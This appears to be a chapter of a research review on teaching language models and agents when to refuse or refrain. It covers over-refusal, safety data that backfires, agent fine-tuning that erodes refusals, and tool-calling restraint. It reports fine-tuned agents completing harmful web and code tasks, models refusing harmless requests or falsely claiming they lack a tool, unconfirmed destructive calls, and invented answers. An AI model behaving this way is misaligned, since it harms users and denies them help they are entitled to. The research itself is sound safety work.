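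The kind of helpful example may matter too. An earlier version with about the same share of general data wrongly refused eight of the 34 requests, including some about helping a friend in crisis. The researchers nearly doubled the number of helpful examples, giving extra weight to such crises, and wrong refusals fell to four. The difference is again small, but the final model also did well on larger tests, refusing 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

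### When safety data makes a model less safe

Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. A common remedy is to mix in safety examples, but how well this works depends heavily on the examples. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 per task.

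After training on the tasks alone, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave unsafe responses to an average of 20.24% of harmful requests. Adding random examples from the safety dataset Aegis reduced this to 7.50%, but adding random examples from another safety dataset, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.23%. BeaverTails also made the other two models less safe.

The likely reason is that "safety data" can include harmful answers. BeaverTails consists of questions and answers that people have labelled as safe or unsafe, so a model trained to imitate a random sample can learn to give unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples. Two selection methods that first picked out actual refusals of harmful requests brought the rate down to 27.89% and 31.13%, which was still worse than adding no safety data. Even with Aegis, choosing the longest responses raised the rate to 53.74%.

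The researchers also varied the mixing ratio for one task, school mathematics. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data made them much safer, but in some cases a larger amount raised the rate of unsafe responses again. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the limited range of risks in the selected examples. Mixes that made a model safer generally also increased over-refusal on XSTest.

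Refusal examples seem most useful for requests the model would otherwise have answered. Zhang and colleagues sorted harmful requests from Aegis by whether the model already refused them, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on requests the model had answered improved safety more than training on those it had refused. The DataRx method uses a finer score, based on how closely the model's internal activity resembles a typical refusal. It compares this resemblance for the model's own response and the recommended one, and selects the examples with the largest gap. With BeaverTails, this reduced the rate for Llama 3 to 13.70%. Hard negative mining uses the same principle when it trains a detector on its own false alarms.

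### Harmless requests that look harmful

Well-chosen refusals can still cause over-refusal if the training set has no harmless counterparts to them. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of choosing refusals well from the effect of including harmless counterparts by training the same model on three sets of 2,400 examples. The percentages are averages over several benchmarks.

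| Training examples | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless look-alikes halved the needless refusals, and unsafe responses rose by only 2.3 percentage points. The same model trained on all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak, a much larger public dataset that also contains both kinds of request, refused about as many look-alikes (28.5%) and gave more unsafe responses (10.8%). The choice of harmful requests and look-alikes apparently mattered more than their number.

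Harmless requests that sound dangerous are hard to collect because people rarely write them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated 16,000 of them for *FalseReject*. One language model wrote the requests, and another judged whether they were harmful. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model from a separate group refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. People then reviewed the requests for a test set of 1,100.

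Several of 29 models available in early 2025 did badly on this test. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than half of the requests, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. Model size didn't predict compliance. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 78% of requests, and one with 405 billion complied with 56%. These rates don't measure how often people met needless refusals in everyday use, because the test included only requests that at least one model had already refused.

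Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave useful responses to 99% of look-alikes after this training, compared with 57% after training on general data alone. On OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal, the share rose from 45% to 65%. The OR-Bench gain is probably the better guide to how the model would handle new requests, because the same process produced FalseReject's training and test sets. The model remained about as safe as before.

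When Llama 3 was trained only on general reasoning examples, it responded safely to 17% of the harmful requests in a test called AdvBench. Adding FalseReject raised this to 100%, even though its requests are meant to be harmless. This may be because each response in FalseReject identifies a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, answers the safe one and explains the concern about the other. The model could learn what makes a request harmful from these explanations, even in examples where it was right to help. The experiment did not include look-alikes with plain answers, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed.

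### Refusals with and without a reason

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations more directly in *Think Before Refusal*. They fine-tuned 15 models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on 1,800 general examples and 200 refusals of harmful requests. The refusals stood alone in one version of the data, while in two others each followed a short rationale written either by the model itself or by GPT-4.

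When trained on bare refusals, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 64% of the safe requests in XSTest. When trained on refusals with GPT-4's rationales, it complied with 96% and still refused essentially all of the harmful requests. GPT-4's rationales generally worked better than the models' own. In a further experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version, over-refusal kept falling as Si and colleagues raised the share of refusals with a rationale from none to all. When asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the model trained on bare refusals declined to help with "illegal or harmful activities". The model trained only on refusals with rationales described the request as a programming matter and then answered it.

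These results suggest that the fifth form of neglect, refrain cases without their reasons, does measurable harm. The rationales may have helped by teaching the models why some requests are harmful, or merely by teaching them to write a sentence of analysis before responding. Writing an analysis first helps even without new training. When Si and colleagues prompted an existing chat version of Llama 2 to explain each question before answering, its compliance with safe requests rose from 84% to 94%.

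Many of the rationales also contained little reasoning. The examples that the models imitated when writing them mostly just restated each request. The GPT-4 sample, about killing a neighbour's dog, contained only the remark that people should deal with pets safely and legally. Preventing the trained models from writing any analysis before they answer would help separate the two explanations. If over-refusal stayed low, the models would have learned something from the reasons.

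### Safe completions

All of this training still has the model choose between complying and refusing. OpenAI moved away from that choice with GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded slightly more sinister. It had learned to respond based on the user's apparent intent, although the risk lay in the details of the answer.

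The new method begins with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of response. If a request is harmless, the model answers it directly. If a full answer would be risky, it gives a "safe completion", which is limited to general information. If even that would be unsafe, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. The training examples also include reasoning about the relevant safety policy.

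Reinforcement learning then scores each response for helpfulness and for safety, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0 and 0.1. Adding them would give 1 and 1.1, so the dangerous answer would do almost as well as the refusal. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer way to reach the user's goal, so a refusal with a useful alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. This gives the model a reason to do more than decline, and it addresses the fourth form of neglect, in which restraint gets no more reward than failure.

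Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The human reviewers' ratings are better evidence because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the old version.

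The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the safety training may not explain the whole change, but the smaller models showed a similar shift. The one setback in the controlled comparison was a slight increase in unsafe responses to malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think most of these responses were of low severity.

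Safe completions suit chat because an answer can be more or less detailed. Deleting a folder can't be scaled down in the same way, but an agent could list the folders it would remove and ask for approval. A reward for indirect help could favour that over deleting them or giving up.

### Chat models that lean towards inaction

Chat models do not favour action everywhere, as one might expect if training data generally lacked reasons to refrain. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans a series of moral dilemmas, some of which set the benefits of an action against a moral rule. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they were more inclined to endorse doing nothing. The researchers found the same tendency in everyday dilemmas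 adapted from Reddit. By comparing models with and without fine-tuning, they traced it to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

The finding counts against the claim that AI models are generally biased towards action, but it fits the narrower claim that a model leans towards whatever its training data favours in similar situations. Chat data contains many refusals and cautious replies, and over-refusal shows that their influence can spread to requests that only resemble those in the data. The study does not identify which part of chatbot training produced the bias. Human raters who prefer cautious advice could have caused it even if the data contained no refusals.

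A model with omission bias does not necessarily have good judgement about when to refrain. Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether to delete a folder, and "no" again when asked whether to leave it alone. An agent with a delete tool is usually not asked either question before it acts, and fine-tuning on completed tasks can erode even the refusals it learned in chat training.

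## Agents fine-tuned on completed tasks

Developers often turn a chat model into an agent by fine-tuning it on trajectories of finished tasks. Nobody in these trajectories asks for anything harmful, so the model never has a reason to refuse during this training. Several experiments show that this training can weaken the refusals the model learned in chat, and that including refusals in the agent's training data can restore much of that caution.

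### How harmless data weakens refusals

Researchers first noticed the problem in chat models. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, then tested them on harmful instructions. Both models became less safe, but the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ten examples that contained nothing openly toxic but taught them to put obedience first. Both models would then follow almost any harmful instruction. Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning on harmless data might make a model forget its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict.

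The kind of harmless data used in fine-tuning affects whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Refusal weakened in 84 versions, meaning that they complied with at least 10 percentage points more harmful requests than before. In the main experiment, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 versions trained on it, while school mathematics and medical exam questions did so in only three of 42. After 1,600 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave steps for robbing a bank, but after the same amount of mathematics it still refused. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after training on the same mathematics problems.

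Neither Alpaca nor the mathematics set trains a model to refuse, so a lack of refusals can't be the whole explanation. The rest may be how closely the training data resembles harmful requests. Alpaca consists largely of instructions that the model then follows, and a request for help with a robbery has the same form. Mathematics problems don't resemble anything a model would refuse. Agent trajectories also start with an instruction and end with the agent completing it, so they probably resemble Alpaca more than mathematics, although Cao and colleagues did not test agents.

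### Five models before and after agent training

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested agents in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They used two datasets of harmless demonstrations, one of tasks on websites and one of problems solved by writing and running code. They fine-tuned three open models separately on each dataset, and two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the code data only.

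The researchers tested useful web work on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 everyday tasks on sites such as a forum and an online shop. They tested useful coding on MINT-ALFWorld, where the agent writes code to do household chores in a text simulation. For harmful web tasks, they built WebDojo, which has 63 tasks such as buying drugs or posting abuse on simulated sites. They also used 2,085 risky coding tasks from RedCode-Exec, such as deleting the file that holds a computer's user accounts.

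| Model and domain | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
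| Qwen 2.5 7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Harmful completions rose in all eight comparisons, and refusals fell in six. The conference version of the paper (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2026) revises the web figures but keeps the main pattern, with Llama's harmful completions rising from 32.9% to 64.4% and its refusals falling from 26.0% to 6.9%.

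Harmful completions can rise because a model has become more competent, even if it is no more willing to do harm. Before training, the three open models could finish only 2% to 6% of the ordinary web tasks, so they probably attempted some harmful ones and failed. In the original figures, Llama's harmful web task completions rose from 15 to 39, while its refusals fell by 15. Even if every lost refusal became a completion, nine of the 24 added completions would need another explanation, and added competence is the obvious one. Qwen completed 27 more harmful web tasks and also refused six more, so competence could account for its entire rise.

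Refusal rates are therefore the better measure of willingness, but the web results are weak evidence. GLM and Qwen each refused only two of the 63 tasks before training, so their refusal rates could hardly fall. GLM's increase was only one task, and it disappears in the revised figures. The web agents' instructions also included the line "try your best not to reject user's demand", which may have kept refusals low throughout. And because WebDojo detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't", it could miss a refusal worded differently.

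The code results are stronger because the test is much larger and all five models refused less after training, although GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell by only three points. Llama's results are the most informative. It completed exactly as many useful tasks as before, but many more harmful ones, and it almost stopped refusing. Greater skill is therefore a less likely explanation here, though simulated chores are an imperfect measure of skill at running risky scripts.

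The experiment by Hahm and colleagues shows that training on completed tasks can weaken refusals. They did not train a comparison model on the same tasks with refusals mixed in, so it is unclear how much of the weakening comes from the absence of refusals in the training data.

### The first word of the response

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the first few tokens often determine whether it refuses. When told to buy cocaine, the original Llama model had a 76.7% probability of starting with "I", and it went on to say that it couldn't help. After fine-tuning, the agent had a 99.2% probability of starting with "#", which opens a comment naming the next thing to click. It then clicked on a link to illicit substances. The probability that it would start with its exit command was 0.04%. The purchase had become routine in the sense defined earlier, because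 the agent acted without checking or stopping. Part of the shift is only a change in format, since harmless steps also start with "#".

The fine-tuned models still seem to represent the harm internally. Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last position before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others.

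This counts against the idea that the models had forgotten which requests are harmful. The evidence is weaker for requests from unfamiliar sources, where the weakened versions kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Hahm and colleagues found a similar pattern in their web agents, whose internal activity indicated harm when averaged across the input but not at the final token.

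If the information is still there, a different opening to the response might be enough to bring back the refusal. Hahm and colleagues forced every response from the Llama agents to start with "I can't". The web agent then refused all the harmful tasks, but its success on useful tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The code agent's success on useful tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%, and it still completed 48.1% of the harmful tasks, down from 63.4%. The starting figures differ somewhat from those in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why. Because the opening is the same for every request, it works like a change in the ratio of cases in the formula for the log-odds of acting. It pushes every decision towards refusal without helping the agent tell harmful tasks from useful ones.

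Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard or PING, looks for an opening that leaves the decision to the agent:

1. GPT-4o writes several candidate openings.
2. The agent tries each one on a few harmful and harmless tasks.
3. Each opening earns a score for refusals of harmful tasks plus non-refusals of harmless ones.
4. GPT-4o sees the best openings and writes new candidates, and the search repeats.

The sentence selected for the Llama web agent says that it will help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful ones. According to the conference version by Hahm and colleagues, PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 66.2 percentage points on the web and 44.6 on code, while useful work fell by an average of 1.8 points in each. The closed models don't let a developer write the start of a response, so PING added the sentence to the end of the user's prompt instead.

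PING works without retraining, which supports the view that the agents had kept some ability to recognise harm. But even with PING, the Llama code agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks and the Qwen one 29.9%. The position of the added sentence also matters. In a separate test with the Llama web agent, a sentence at the start of the response produced refusals in 79.4% of harmful tasks, compared with 14.3% for one optimised for the end of the user's prompt.

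### Refusals in the agent's own training data

A more direct fix is to add the missing cases to the training data. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a gap between chat and tool use. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused roughly 90% or more of harmful requests for information, but fewer than 20% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test for agents with tools. This is the third form of neglect, where a model has seen refusals in one setting but not another.

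The researchers collected 240 sequences of actions that can serve a harmful purpose, such as a web search followed by changes to files. Language models wrote both harmful and harmless requests from the same sequences, so that the tools alone would not reveal whether to refuse. Some of the harmless requests came from security testing and medical research and resembled harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful requests, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless ones in a simulated environment. The full set had 18,749 examples, including 4,010 ordinary ones from public tool-use datasets.

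Fine-tuning on this data raised three models' refusal rates on AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 0% to 79.5%, from 21.6% to 85.8% and from 52.8% to 88.6%. Their refusal rates on matching harmless tasks rose from almost zero to 2.8%, 5.7% and 12.5%. The data needed both harmful and harmless requests. One of the models refused far fewer harmful tasks when the researchers removed the harmful requests from its training data. When they removed the harmless ones instead, its score on useful tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%, and it refused more of them. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests to the fine-tuned models raised correct refusals to between 88.6% and 97.2%, but it also raised needless refusals to between 18.2% and 29.0%.

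*Learning When to Act or Refuse* gives the agent a refusal tool that it can call at any step. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of AgentHarm's harmful tasks as plain tool-calling agents. With the refusal tool and a prompt that invited them to check for safety, they refused over 90% of the harmful tasks, but also 19% and 24% of the harmless ones, respectively. This closely parallels how the detectors made fewer false reports of people when they could also choose "bag" or "jacket".

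The researchers then trained four open models with RL, using a language model to pick the safer and more appropriate of two trajectories. The effects depended on how each model behaved before training. Qwen 2.5 learned to refuse 87% of harmful tasks, and its harm score halved. Phi-4 was already overcautious, and training cut its needless refusals by 56% but made it somewhat less safe. A judge that compares whole trajectories can correct a model that refuses too little or too much, whereas training on extra refusals only pushes a model to refuse more.

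AgentHarm's harmful tasks are explicitly malicious, but the employee who asks for more storage space has no bad intentions, and the harm depends on what is in the folder. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied a situation closer to the employee's. They trained an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, and tested it on OS-BLIND, where instructions sound harmless but lead to harm in context. Their full dataset had 2,199 trajectories of completed tasks, 81 refusals, and 460 "risk-handling" trajectories, in which the agent avoids a hazard such as a fake login page and still finishes the job. They trained on different mixes of this data for the same number of steps.

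| Training data | Useful tasks completed | Harmful outcomes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Completed tasks and risk handling | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Completed tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Completed tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Hahm and colleagues did not make this comparison. Refusals made up only 3% of the full dataset, yet training without them reduced the share of harmful outcomes avoided from 66.3% to 13.0%. The cause was the absence of refusals from the data rather than the erosion of existing caution, because the original model avoided only 5.0% of harmful outcomes before this training.

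The avoidance score, however, counts refusals, safe completions and accidental failures alike, so an agent that refused tasks it could have finished safely would still score well. Useful work on a separate test stayed about the same, so the agent had not simply stopped working. But when Kang and colleagues replaced the risk-handling examples with more refusals, useful work fell by 6.5 points and avoidance hardly changed. An agent apparently needs examples of working around a hazard as well as examples of stopping.

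The gain also persisted when Kang and colleagues trained the agent further on ordinary tasks, using RL that rewarded only task completion. Useful work rose to 54.2%, and avoidance fell by two points to 64.3%.

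## Tool-calling data and the decision not to call

An agent should refrain from many tool calls even when the request is harmless. The tool may not do what the user needs, a necessary detail may be missing, or the user may not have approved an irreversible step. The datasets of requests and calls that developers use to teach tool calling contain few examples where the right decision was to make no call. Adding such examples helps, but a model trained on them can improve at one kind of restraint and get worse at another.

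### How a tool-calling corpus is made

The model receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. To use one, the model writes a call in a fixed format, such as get_weather("Palo Alto", "today"), and ordinary software runs the call and returns the result. A training example contains a request, a list of tools and the right call.

Language models now write many of these examples. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, used this approach to produce 60,000 public examples with 3,673 working tools. A language model reads the descriptions of a few tools, then writes a request and the call that should answer it. The example has to pass three checks:

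1. The format check confirms that the answer is a well-formed call to one of the listed tools.
2. The execution check runs the call and discards the example if the call fails.
3. In the semantic check, another language model judges whether the result meets the request.

When Liu and colleagues put examples that the checks had rejected back into the training data, the trained models did worse, so the checks improve the calls. But a correct decision not to call can't pass the checks, because it contains nothing to run. The third check also discards requests that the tools can't fulfil. Some of these could have served as near misses, with "no suitable tool" as the correct answer. All four types of request in the corpus end in at least one call.

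Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, built a corpus of 1.5 million trajectories with tools from 495 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. Their main filter discards every trajectory without a tool call. To add examples of not calling, they shuffled the tools so that the available ones could not serve the request, and kept only trajectories with no calls. These made up 40,000 of the 119,300 examples they used for fine-tuning. When they added the parts of the corpus one at a time, this part raised a 14-billion-parameter model's overall score on a standard test of tool calling from 60.2% to 64.7%, the largest gain of any part.

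Training a model only on tool calls can greatly narrow what it can do. *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025) describes a model for robots that became much better at tool calling after fine-tuning on an existing dataset, but could then handle nothing else. Its developers then added training examples with ordinary answers to requests unrelated to the tools.

### Irrelevance detection

The standard test is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). One part of it measures irrelevance detection. The model receives a request and one or more tools that can't serve it, and should call none of them. In one example, the request is for the area of a triangle and the tool calculates body mass index. The score is the fraction of test prompts to which the model correctly responds without a call (*LoopTool*, 2025).

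A model that never calls a tool would get a perfect score for holding back. On the June 2024 leaderboard, which Liu and colleagues reproduce, one version of Mistral Small correctly held back on 99.58% of the unsuitable requests, but it got only 2% of simple calls right in one part of the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo held back on only 2.08% of the unsuitable requests. The score also ignores what the model does instead of calling, so a model that makes up an answer does as well as one that explains that no tool fits.

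*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that as small models fine-tuned on the APIGen corpus got better at writing calls, they got worse at recognising when no tool fitted. The researchers took 7,500 examples from the corpus, removed the correct tool from each example's list of tools and replaced the answer with an empty list. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples at a time, varying the share of these refrain cases. A larger share made the model better at recognising when no tool fitted and worse at calling, as the formula for the log-odds of acting would suggest. The best overall score came at about 10%, though the researchers warn that other models and datasets may need a different share.

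The finished 7-billion-parameter Hammer model scored 72.9% on irrelevance detection, below the 79.8% of xLAM-7B, a model from the APIGen project. The two started from different base models, so the gap is weak evidence of what the added examples did. xLAM-7B's score suggests that it learned when not to call a tool from something other than the four types of request in its corpus, since all four require a call.

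Lin and colleagues also found that models rely heavily on tool names. When they replaced the names in a test with random strings, a small xLAM model did much worse, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed. They therefore hid the names while training Hammer, which forced it to use the descriptions. A model that relies on familiar names to choose its calls may also rely on them when deciding whether to refrain from a call.

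### Calling, asking and declining

A model that shouldn't call a tool still has to choose another response. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests models on questions with four options: call a tool, ask the user for more information, say that the request can't be met, or answer directly. Every question requires live data, a database or a specialised tool, so a model that answers directly is always making the answer up.

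The test consists of 3,652 questions, mostly adapted from the Berkeley leaderboard. In some, the researchers removed a detail that the tool requires, so the model should ask for it. In others, they replaced the request with a related one that the tool can't serve, such as a request for a student's grades when the tool only finds student records. These related requests are harder than most of the leaderboard's own questions in which the tool doesn't fit the request.

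When the list of tools was empty, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose to call a tool 67% of the time. But of the models tested, only the Llama models called tools almost regardless of the question. Qwen and xLAM models often correctly made no call, then gave an invented answer or asked an unnecessary question instead of saying they couldn't help. An irrelevance score would count those responses as correct.

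Ross and colleagues blame public training data, which they say contains far more examples of calling tools than of not calling them. The contents of these corpora are not always clear; they say the popular Hermes corpus has no requests paired with unsuitable tools, while Xu and colleagues list it as having some. Ross and colleagues trained a model on existing corpora, then tried two ways of adding examples of asking and declining. One had the model imitate the right response, and the other used preference pairs, each with a right response and a wrong one.

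| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Right choice on When2Call | Correct calls on the leaderboard | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing corpora only | 49.1% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| Added examples to imitate | 68.2% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Added preference pairs | 70.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Training by imitation made the model somewhat too reluctant to call tools, and training on preference pairs avoided this. The method may not explain the whole difference, because the preference set was also larger and included extra pairs that contrasted a correct call with a faulty one. A 4-billion-parameter model still lost some calling accuracy when trained on the pairs, though less than with imitation.

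Training on examples of not calling a tool can also have almost no effect. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), researchers tried to stop a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from using tools for questions it could answer by itself. The model made 0.94 calls per task before training, 0.95 after fine-tuning on 900 examples that included both tool calls and direct answers, and 1.00 after fine-tuning on 6,000. A method that combines a probe with a prefilled start to the response cut the rate to 0.58 calls per task, while accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%. As with the web agents of Hahm and colleagues, the model seemed to have useful information that its ordinary responses didn't reflect.

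### Labelling tools by what they do

In the tests so far, a call is correct if the tool fits the request and the inputs are right. A call to delete the shared folder could pass on both counts and still be a disaster. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, therefore labelled each tool by its effect on the world. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office where an agent has 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. Each of the four effects implies a rule:

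| Effect | What a call does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes something from its inputs | Find the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a meeting | First read what you are about to change |
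| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete a meeting, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. Each tool also has a label for whether a repeated call does further harm. Cancelling an order twice has the same result as cancelling it once, but sending an email twice delivers a second copy.

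These labels let software check an agent's work without human graders or a language model as judge. The checker takes the record of an agent's calls and replays them on a fresh copy of the office. The agent succeeds if the office ends up in the requested state, its answer contains the necessary facts and nothing else has changed. The checker also looks for three violations:

- a destructive call that the user had not confirmed
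- a repeated write that duplicates its effect, such as a second copy of a meeting
- a write to something that the agent had not first read

Many real tools already have similar labels. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project lists hints for whether a tool only reads data, whether it may be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so an unlabeled tool counts as one that may make destructive changes. But the labels are not guaranteed to be accurate. Kovalenko and Redchych add that small open models are not trained to act on these labels and often never see them. In most of their own experiments, too, the model saw only each tool's name, description and inputs, plus written instructions to confirm irreversible actions and ask for missing information.

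### Too many refusals, then too few

Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 5,976 correct trajectories from the simulated office and 15,001 from three public corpora. The model's success rate on new office tasks of the same kinds rose from 53% to 99%. The original model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks, despite its instructions, while the fine-tuned model made none.

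On the Berkeley leaderboard, however, the model had almost stopped calling tools. Its accuracy on the requests written by the leaderboard's developers fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The original model had made a call for each of 400 simple Python requests, but the new one answered 374 of them without a call. In 255 of those answers, it said it didn't have access to the tool it had just been given. Its irrelevance detection score rose from 88.8% to 95.8%, which, viewed alone, would have looked like progress.

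The researchers traced the problem to refusal templates in the public data, stock phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that…". These appeared in about 780 trajectories from one corpus, roughly 4% of the whole training set. About 16% of all examples began without a call, so the overall ratio can't explain why the model made no call for 94% of the simple requests. Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to give the stock refusal to anything that looked like a request for a computation. Chat models make a similar mistake when they refuse to explain how to kill weeds. The office tests didn't reveal the problem because each task either needed a call or was plainly unrelated to the tools.

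They then removed 1,751 public trajectories with refusal templates, limited the number that began without a call, and dropped an arithmetic question from the office data. Trained on this filtered data, the model reached 84.8% on the leaderboard's calls, but its irrelevance detection fell to 75.0%, well below the original 88.8%. The filter had removed useful examples of declining along with the bad ones. (Because the researchers made all three changes together, the results don't show how much each contributed.)

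All 14,999 remaining public trajectories contained a tool call. The office data included some requests that needed no tool, but none where a tool only looked suitable. Most of the model's new errors were on requests of this second kind. When a user asked for an external rate of return, it called a tool for the internal rate, and when another asked about compound interest, it called a mortgage calculator. In a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same training reduced irrelevance detection from 81.2% to 35.4%. Falcon3, a 3-billion-parameter model, refrained from calling a tool on only about a third of the requests where none was suitable, both before and after training.

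### Learning to decline and forgetting to confirm

Kovalenko and Redchych tried three repairs, each starting from the original model and the filtered data. They tested the resulting models on the leaderboard and in a simulated online shop with 17 tools that never appeared in training. The shop's destructive calls are buying, cancelling and refunding.

| Training data | Correct calls | Irrelevance detection | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks |
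|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0% | 88.8% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Unfiltered | 31.4% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 37 |
| Filtered | 84.8% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Filtered, with missing-tool declines | 87.0% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 42 |
| Filtered, with effect labels | 85.5% | 75.0% | 83.9% | 19 |
| Filtered, with near-miss declines | 86.7% | 89.6% | 73.9% | 64 |

The missing-tool declines came from 299 office tasks with the necessary tool removed, so that the agent had to say what it lacked. Training on them didn't change irrelevance detection. The model had learned to decline when a tool was absent, but on the leaderboard a tool with a plausible name is always present. The examples did help with requests to reply to an email that didn't exist, which the agent handled correctly 58% of the time instead of 19%. But they sometimes taught smaller models to be inactive in general. Falcon3 went from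 6.2 calls per shop task to almost none.

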